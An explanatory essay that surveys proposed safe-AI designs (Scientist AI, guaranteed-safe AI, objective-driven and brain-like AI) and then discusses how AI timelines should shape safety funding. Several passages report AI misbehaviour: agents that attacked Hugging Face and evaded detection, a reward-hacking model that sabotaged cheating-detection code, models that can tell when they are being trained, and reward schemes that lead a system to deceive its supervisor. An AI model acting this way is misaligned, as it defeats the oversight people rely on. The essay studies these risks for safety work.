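Yoshua Bengio thinks the main danger comes from agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

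*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the design into three stages. First, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a company announces that its drug works, the record becomes "the company said that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug works. "The drug works" becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value. Verified measurements and proofs can enter the data as facts.

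In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all these records. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of working, and companies announce success for 95% of drugs that work and 80% of drugs that don't. The announcement raises the probability only to 54%. Suppose also that independent trials succeed for 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. A successful trial then raises the probability to 91%. A system trained to imitate the company's writing would have learned to praise the drug. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

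In the third stage, ordinary code releases or withholds each answer. It first uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would change the chance of a specified harm. If the chance is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the odds of harm rise about tenfold. The code withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set limit. It can check another AI system's proposed actions in a similar way.

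The central rule, which Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The rule excludes rewards for pleasing users, and also some practices that look harmless. For example, a company might compare several traffic forecasters and keep the one whose forecasts prove most accurate after publication. That forecaster may be accurate because its forecasts send drivers into the jams it predicted.

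Even without any such reward, forecasts can change events. If a trusted system announces a 90% chance of a run on a bank, depositors may start one. The 2025 proposal included the option of predicting what would happen in an imaginary world where the system has no influence, but those predictions would be less useful in the real world. In the newer design, the Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the code looks for an announcement that would still be correct once people had heard it. Both 5% and 90% might qualify, in which case the code would follow a written rule that people can read, such as choosing the safer one. That choice would still influence what happens to the bank.

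### Whether a predictor stays free of goals

The main objection is that a network trained only to predict might still develop its own goals. To predict people well, it has to represent their plans and deceptions, and nobody can inspect a large network thoroughly enough to be sure it isn't planning or deceiving too.

Bengio and colleagues reply with a theorem. They group possible Predictors by how well they score in training, and call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the safety check would raise the risk of harm above a set limit. They prove that

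P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, but it is difficult to show that R and C are small. The paper's example for R is a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot and harms 100 users by wrongly approving 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of those mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the share is this small almost entirely because the example does. A network that had learned one bad habit, such as underestimating slow psychological harm,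 could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one network in a thousand had that habit, R would be at least about 0.001.

The argument for C is that training does not reward causing harm, so nothing in it favours dangerous Predictors. This is plausible if developers follow the rule strictly, but a company would find that hard because companies routinely keep the versions of a product that customers like best.

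They suggest testing the argument by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

A network might also hide what it has learned. The design discourages this by including the Predictor's explanations in the calculation, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion lowers the training score. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that this doesn't cover knowledge the network can't put into words. They have not yet finished an algorithm for rewriting the data or tested the main assumptions. Their argument also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

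*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the design would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer in a system that also has independent verification and operational controls. This smaller role seems more reasonable, because the design's guarantee depends on two numbers nobody can measure.

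### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and that its managers had not decided what the final product would be. Their immediate aim was a safety check that companies could attach to existing models.

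In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

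LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page presented the design, the theory and some experiments on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. In one experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers use one of these kinds mainly during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently.

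### Guaranteed-safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted AI to have the kind of assurance engineers provide for bridges. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a system with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

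Suppose an AI system drives a train at 20 metres a second. The world model says that the brakes respond within one second and then slow the train by at least 0.8 metres per second every second. The specification is that the train never passes a red signal. The verifier calculates that the train needs at most

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 0.8) = 270 metres

to stop. If the system always brakes at least 270 metres before a red signal, the train can't pass it. The proof is valid for any controller that follows this rule, including a neural network that nobody understands.

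Suppose wet leaves halve the braking force. The train then needs up to 520 metres to stop, and the guarantee fails even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and his co-authors therefore want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. They also allow a range of models, so the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

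The main objection is that no model and specification can cover the real world. Engineers know the physics of braking, but nobody has equations that predict whether a new molecule will be toxic or a message will persuade someone to break the law. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no finite set of rules or examples can fully specify what people prefer, because what counts as better depends on who is asking and why. It recommends relying on prohibitions instead. But a prohibition still has to define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

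Supporters reply that the model needs only enough detail for one specification in one setting. This reply is convincing for trains, power grids and computer code, where engineers already use formal proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can also analyse formally, and cites work on learned models whose error can be measured. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because its users may ask for anything.

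The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" for particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would let an AI system act only while the proof held, and otherwise switch to a simpler controller. No general-purpose AI system is publicly known to operate under such a guarantee.

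### Objective-driven AI

LeCun also claims that AI that plans with a world model would be safer than LLMs. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" in an interview. He thinks training from human feedback makes dangerous outputs less likely but can't rule them out, because an unusual request may still produce one. His alternative, objective-driven AI, would predict the results of many possible plans, discard those that break a safety constraint, and carry out the remaining plan that comes closest to its goal. It would use an LLM to handle language.

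Suppose a robot has to bring a cup of coffee while staying at least half a metre from people. The fastest route takes 20 seconds but passes 30 centimetres from a child. Another route takes 30 seconds and stays 80 centimetres away. The robot takes the slower route, whatever anyone says to it, because the constraint is built into its planner rather than learned from examples.

LeCun says the way such a system is built makes it unable to break its constraints. More precisely, it can't choose a plan that it predicts will break them. If it wrongly predicts that the first route stays 60 centimetres from the child, it will take that route.

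Planning also makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the planner compares 9,000 plans, 3,000 of them unsafe, and the world model misclassifies one in a thousand unsafe plans as safe. About three unsafe plans would then be classified as safe. If they are also shortcuts, the planner will choose one, so a model that is almost always right can still lead to an unsafe action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans, and can persist when it learns from the results.

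The other main objection is that people may make mistakes in the cost function, the formula the planner uses to score how bad each predicted result is. A rule like "don't mislead the customer" is much harder to write as a formula than a rule about distance. LeCun accepts that the cost function or the world model may be wrong, but says engineers can find and correct such errors, unlike the causes of an LLM's false statements. This is an advantage if the errors are small and someone notices them. It helps less if the world model is a large neural network, because engineers would then have to work out why a network made a bad prediction, as they already do with LLMs.

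### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute in California, studies a design he expects but does not advocate. He thinks researchers may build AI that learns roughly as the brain does, without copying any particular brain, and he wants to know how to make it safe before they succeed.

By his account, about 96% of the human brain by volume starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience, building a world model and learning to judge which plans are promising. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits that decide what feels good or bad. They make eating feel good when a person is hungry, for example. A brain-like AI system would have a similar learning part, and programmers would have to write the innate signals for good and bad.

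Those signals are hard to write because the programmers have to do it before the system has learned anything. After training, some pattern in its network will stand for helping a person, but nobody knows in advance where it will be. Byrnes has considered three kinds of signal:

| What the programmers reward | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A supervisor's approval | The system deceives the supervisor whenever it is sure of not getting caught |
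| People's happiness | The system tells people comforting lies that they never discover |
| The system's own concept of being helpful | Its examples mostly show other people helping, and nobody knows how to make it apply the concept to its own actions |

He considers the third the most promising. Its concepts would still break down in unusual cases, so he would also have the system stop and ask people for guidance whenever its motives conflict. In 2021 he admitted that he was placing a lot of hope in this idea, which was still only a sketch.

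Humans are some evidence that a solution exists, since innate signals and ordinary upbringing lead most people to care about others. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand how human social instincts work, preferably before anyone works out how the rest of the brain learns. This is an example of differential technological development within neuroscience. But some people care very little about others, and an AI system with the same instincts would develop under very different conditions from a human child.

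### Whether training on human text gives models human values

LLMs may have avoided part of this problem because they start by learning from human writing. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that this gives them values "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". He thinks AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous" by comparison, and that the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised LLMs first.

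The claim is plausible for a model that has just learned to predict text. It can draw on millions of human examples when asked how to comfort a grieving friend, while an agent trained only on a score, like the one in the boat race, has none. But people also lie, seek power and want to survive, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a system with ordinary human flaws and superhuman abilities could be very dangerous.

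Reinforcement learning can also change what a model learned from text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had started as text predictors. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio notes that agents in this year's incidents took actions that would be crimes if a person took them, and tried to avoid detection. Whatever values those agents had learned from text did not prevent this.

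In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

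Their explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up the rest, unless the cheating is permitted. If that is right, models inherit from human text an idea of what bad people are like as well as good ones, and later training can strengthen either. Marblestone's claim is therefore a reason to prefer LLMs as a starting point, but it becomes less reassuring as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Nobody has built a brain-like system of similar ability, so the two cannot be compared directly.

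### Whether developers would accept lower performance

A safer design changes little if companies won't use it. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the lost performance or extra cost of making a system safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that Scientist AI has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, since the honesty that makes its predictions useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is true of predictions, companies mostly want AI that carries out tasks.

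In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that he had found a way to turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that this wouldn't have to cost more than current methods. The published theorem does not cover such agents, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated one.

A safety check for other companies' models requires less of developers, but it also stops some harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A check that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would stop about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. To reduce that to ten, it would have to wrongly stop no more than one harmless action in 10,000. Until it is that accurate, companies will be tempted to switch it off.

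Customers and insurers could give companies a reason to use safer designs. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, so a company might accept slower agents in order to get insurance. Governments could also require such checks for the riskiest uses. Without such pressure, a design that performs noticeably worse will probably be used only where mistakes are very expensive.

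The safer design may also come too late. LeCun expects everyone to recognise by early 2027 that a new approach is needed, but he doesn't expect a solution by then. According to Wiblin, critics of Scientist AI worry that it may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero's safety check avoids part of this problem because it can be useful without replacing LLMs. But it has to predict what a more capable agent's plan would do, even when the plan is designed to look harmless. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but it may not be much easier when the harm would appear only months later.

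## The value of safety research when timelines are deeply uncertain

A safety project that takes ten years is very valuable if human-level AI is 20 years away and nearly worthless if it is three years away. Anyone comparing projects therefore needs some view of when human-level AI will arrive, but experts' forecasts differ by decades. Funders can combine the forecasts into one or look for plans that do reasonably well whichever is right.

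### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A casino deals with risk. It can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the odds and can calculate roughly what it will earn over a million spins. An insurer that covers a new rocket's first flight deals with uncertainty. The rocket has no flight record, but engineers broadly agree on how rockets fail, so they can estimate a probability that the insurer and its customer will accept in negotiating the price.

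In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

Some AI forecasters extend recent trends in what AI can do, while others estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Nobody has shown which approach is right, and forecasters reach very different probabilities. They may also value the outcomes differently. One person might count the lives lost in every year without AI-designed medicines, while another might care mostly about avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

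More data may not settle the dispute soon. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. For example, a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be close to human-level AI or far from it, depending on how hard the other 20% are.

### Forecasters' timelines

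Ord's *Broad Timelines* compares his own forecast with that of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is well known for expecting human-level AI soon. The table adds the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute and from AI Impacts, which ran the survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
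| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI on sale that matches a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts (asked in 2023) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
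| AI Impacts (asked in 2023) | Machines that could do every occupation | 2116 |

Different definitions can't explain the gap of about 20 years between Kokotajlo's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's. His system has to match top experts, which is a higher standard than the Institute's 90th-percentile professional. If the forecasters agreed about everything else, his date should be later, but it is earlier. The Institute also requires that the system be on sale at an acceptable price, which might make its date a few years later.

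A median also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but he gives only a 27% chance that the system he is forecasting will exist by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, while Ord's runs from three years to a hundred. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

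Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a range this broad, because equally well-informed people disagree and nobody has good grounds to assume the others are all wrong. He suggests that a reasonable option is to average three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

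An average still needs weights, and nobody knows what they should be. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting, that superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and that no data show which kind of expertise matters more here. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Forecasters who accurately predict next year's test scores may still be bad at predicting an event decades away.

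Ord warns officials not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns them not to use it as an excuse to wait until the experts agree, since they will probably agree only when there is no time left for a careful response.

### When early work is worth more

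The date of human-level AI also affects which work people should do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness because people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation was more important. Ord thought it quite plausible that such specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

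Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more years of wasted work. A researcher who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 55. Recruitment can multiply, because recruits bring in others. Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. However, growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and a field that grows too fast may lose its standards.

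Another reason to start early is that some research has to happen in sequence, but he was least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which is a weak argument for starting 30 years ahead.

At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median estimate of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. Ord therefore recommended spending the first decade mainly on recruiting, training and setting priorities, and leaving most specialist research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or attract other scientists to the field.

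By this reasoning, a funder should train supervisors early and delay a safeguard for one particular architecture until someone is likely to build that architecture. The timing is harder to decide for theory, because later results depend on earlier ones, which favours starting early, but researchers may be asking the wrong question.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do technical work early as well. Many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 40 years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. Less preparation will have been done in total if AI arrives soon, so each person's work would also count for more.

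Suppose nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance of success, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra researcher-year therefore adds about 100 times as much to the chance of success in the first case.

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years away:

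V(soon) / V(later) = [p(soon)/p(later)] × [n(soon)/n(later)] × [r(later)/r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work people will have done by the time they need a solution. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, whose product is 3.3. By these estimates, the early scenario was much less likely, but work on it was about three times as valuable.

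This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much others do later. In a second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today stays a 1% increase. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The median estimate was three times as much for the later one, giving 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and the later scenario came out ahead.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates varied so much that they could support almost any conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest.

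The inputs have also changed since 2015, and updating only the probability would give a misleading answer. A person who now thinks the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the models would give 15 and 3, both in favour of early scenarios. But many more researchers now study present methods, so the early scenario may no longer be the neglected one. If it has received three times as much work as the later scenario, the second model gives only 0.33, which favours the later one.

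Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social reason why people might neglect unlikely early scenarios. An event with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen, so preparing for it usually looks foolish afterwards, even if the 1% estimate was right. The opposite danger is that a field talks so much about an early date that people stop listening when the date passes. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, and taken its title as a firm prediction.

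### Whether short timelines have more leverage

The leverage of a timeline is how much good a given effort does if that timeline is correct. A funder multiplies this leverage by the timeline's probability to get the expected value of the effort.

People who want to concentrate on short timelines usually argue that work on them has the most leverage. Governments and universities have barely begun to prepare for human-level AI in the next few years. If it came that soon, it would probably be more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. Researchers can also design safeguards for systems much like today's. The people they train will still be useful if human-level AI takes longer, whereas a ten-year project achieves little if it arrives in three years.

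In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what the plan was if AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He thought that date was plausible and knew of no detailed public plan for it. At a minimum, he wrote, companies had to prevent theft of their models and make sure the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not secretly working against them. His first priorities included keeping models' written reasoning readable and building better ways to monitor and restrain them.

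Google DeepMind published its own plan three months later, but most of the detailed proposals so far focus on monitoring and restraining a system whose aims might be bad, and less on how to give it good ones. Some researchers think the field's actual plan is to study present models, gain time, and decide what to do once the design is clearer. That is sensible if human-level AI is ten years away, but if it is two years away, researchers already know most of what they will know about the design by then and should be writing the final plan now.

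Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the usual case for prioritizing short timelines leaves out half of the calculation. Forethought, a research group, calls it a rough note and is less confident than usual in its conclusions. The note considers scenarios in which AI does all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and divides safety work into two kinds. The first reduces the risk that AI seizes power from people. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future will be if people stay in control. The second improves that future, for example by preventing a coup by a few people who control AI, and its value depends on whether people avoid an AI takeover.

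Two people at Forethought each estimated how likely a very good future would be without a takeover. Each row below assumes that the rows above it went well. Each cell lists the two people's estimates in the same order.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
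| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published total | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both people gave the highest value to preventing a takeover in 2035. They thought an earlier date would make it easier for a few people to seize control, and a later one would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. On their figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% or 54% more than preventing one in 2027. A researcher who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good.

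These numbers are fragile. The first person's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, although this doesn't change the ranking. The two people's totals for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. Forethought admits that the same people might have ranked the short scenario highest on another day. A funder still has to consider what happens after a takeover is averted, whatever numbers go into the table.

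Forethought's advice varies by role. Experienced researchers who can start at once should probably focus on shorter timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if little time is left. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, since they need time to build organisations that can spend large sums well. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large in ten years. People working on other aspects of the future should perhaps focus on timelines longer than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

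The relative probability of the scenarios can still reverse these conclusions. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. On the first person's figures, her leverage is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in 2027 and 0.27 in 2035. But if she thinks 2035 is three times as likely, the later scenario gets a weight of 3 × 0.27 = 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the earlier one. By late 2026, the 2027 scenario also leaves only about a year, which is too little for most research that hasn't already started.

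In an interview with Wiblin in August 2026, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but argued for a balanced portfolio. In his essay, he suspects that AI safety specialists already put more into short timelines than a sensible hedge requires, while governments put in too little. He gives the example of a book that takes five years to write, publish and have an effect. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within those five years, the book loses about 20% of its value, much less than people tend to assume when they dismiss slow projects.

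### Handing unfinished agendas to AI researchers

If AI systems take over much of AI research, even a theory that people would need decades to finish might be useful soon. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people should keep working on such theories because AI systems could complete them. An unfinished agenda gives people something specific to ask for, so they would rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few immediate uses, and less to monitoring, which is already useful.

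Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that somebody also has to tell the AIs doing research to work on the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic thought company leaders would make that choice, so theorists should spend more time persuading others that their ideas are credible and postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. John Wentworth answered that outsiders could give the work to commercial models, because several companies compete to sell AI that is close to the best available.

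Lucas Teixeira doubted that outsiders would have enough computing power to keep up with the companies' own research. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models once those models became dangerous in cyberattacks. He added that if progress became very fast, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with a far weaker system. In 2026, an internal version of Astra produced some of OpenAI's new mathematics before outsiders could use the model, which partly supports his view.

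Charbel-Raphaël accepted the basic argument but thought short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Working on decision theory takes time away from testing current models or working on policy. If the theory is mistaken, handing it over could entrench the mistake. Theorists also have an obvious interest in an argument that lets them continue their existing work.

The most basic objection is that people would be asking an AI they can't yet trust to work out how to make AI trustworthy. A mathematical proof reduces this problem because a computer can check it, so people don't have to trust its author. But the computer can't check whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. People who want to hand a research agenda over to AI therefore need to explain how they would recognise a good result, and that explanation may be the most valuable part of their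 unfinished work.

Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave automated alignment researchers no advantage on average, but this is only weak evidence on the dispute because people had spent at most a day on each idea. A better test would give some agents an agenda that people had developed for years and others only the question, then have judges compare the results blind. Until someone runs that test, it's reasonable to spend some money on making theories easier to hand over, but the prospect of a handover is a poor reason to spend most of the money on theory.

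Some safety research can't be left to future AI, however capable, because the data takes years to collect. One commenter compared this to research on ageing, where AI may analyse the data much faster but people still have to live long enough to provide it. Records of how people use AI over several years, or of how institutions respond to failures, also take time to build up.

### A worked portfolio

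Suppose a funder can pay for safety research on present systems, theory that assumes no particular design, or the training of researchers. The table gives each option an invented value for short, medium and long AI timelines. Forecaster A assigns these timelines probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while Forecaster B assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Short | Medium | Long | Expected value for A | Expected value for B | Largest regret |
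|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present systems | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Theory | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Training researchers | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Half present systems, half training | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.45 | 4.85 | 4 |

Under A's forecast, research on present systems has the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4. Under B's, training has the highest, at 6.0. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help much, because the choice then depends on how much to trust each forecaster, and nobody knows how to measure that. With equal weights, training leads by 5.25 to 5.05. If the funder trusts A slightly more and gives that forecast 60% of the weight, research on present systems leads by 5.32 to 5.10.

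Regret is the difference between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best single option would have achieved. If AI arrives late, present-systems research is worth 1 and theory would have been worth 8, so present-systems research has a regret of 7, its largest in any scenario. The largest regret for an even split between present systems and training is 4.

Neither forecaster thinks the split is best, but each expects it to score only about 1 lower in expected value than their own favourite. The other forecaster's favourite would score 1.9 lower by A's forecast and 2.3 lower by B's. The split is therefore a reasonable compromise for a committee whose members can't agree on a forecast.

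The calculation assumes that half the money achieves half as much. The split would look better if the first grants in each area went to the best projects, and worse if each area needed a large minimum sum to achieve anything.

The answer also depends on which options the funder lists. Suppose someone adds a programme to build up AI safety research in China, worth 0, 3 and 12 in the three scenarios. The best possible result in the long scenario rises from 8 to 12. The largest regret of present-systems research rises from 7 to 11, moving it from the lowest of the single options to the highest, although nothing about the research has changed. The largest regret of the even split doubles to 8. An even split between present systems and the new programme would have a largest regret of 5.5.

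The list of scenarios matters as much. A committee that leaves out the short scenario will find that training has a largest regret of only 1. A committee that leaves out the long scenario will prefer present systems, with a largest regret of 3. Either committee could present its plan as cautious, even though its choice of scenarios had determined the result.

Scenarios based only on dates can also hide a change of design. In the medium scenario, the 4 for present systems might be the average of 8 if LLMs are still the leading design and 0 if something else has replaced them. A funder who put everything into present systems would then have a regret of 7 in half of the medium cases. So it is better to list dates and designs together, such as "medium timeline, new design", even if the probabilities are rough.

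With equal weight on both forecasts, a funder who knew the right scenario in advance could expect 8.4, compared with 5.25 for the best single option. Nobody will know this in advance, but the gap shows that watching for signs of which scenario is coming could be quite valuable.

### RAND's advice on changing plans

RAND's 2026 study was intended to help with planning under uncertain timelines. AI models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to sort actions by how much their value depends on the timeline. Building technical expertise in government, evaluating AI systems and tracking their abilities are useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and whether or not it comes from a new design. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make sense mainly if timelines are short, while retraining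 workers gradually makes sense mainly if they are long.

A common argument for preparing early is that doing too little would be far more harmful than doing too much. Sarma and colleagues partly accept this argument, but point out that, taken far enough, it can justify almost any spending. Money spent on unlikely dangers can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines, so they recommend starting immediately with those that can be finished quickly.

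Governments should base different actions on different evidence. They should act on a dangerous capability when tests first show it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They can wait for actual changes in jobs and wages before helping displaced workers, provided they have set up the programmes beforehand. Research and training should continue throughout, since stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes years of work.

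For decisions that do depend on the timeline, Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers. They suggest reconsidering plans based on long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Testing for the first trigger requires longer tasks than METR had at the start of 2026. The second may be close by Anthropic's own measure. If the company's R&D Automation Index kept rising at its March-to-August rate, it would reach 51% in January 2027.

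They also warn against automatic "trip wires", because people can't specify the right threshold or response in advance. For example, their indicators in early 2026 included FrontierMath, a test on which they said models were still well below experts. By September, Astra scored almost perfectly on the test's hardest problems, but researchers still disagreed about what that implied for human-level AI. A trigger should therefore start a review at which people must either change the plan or explain why they haven't.

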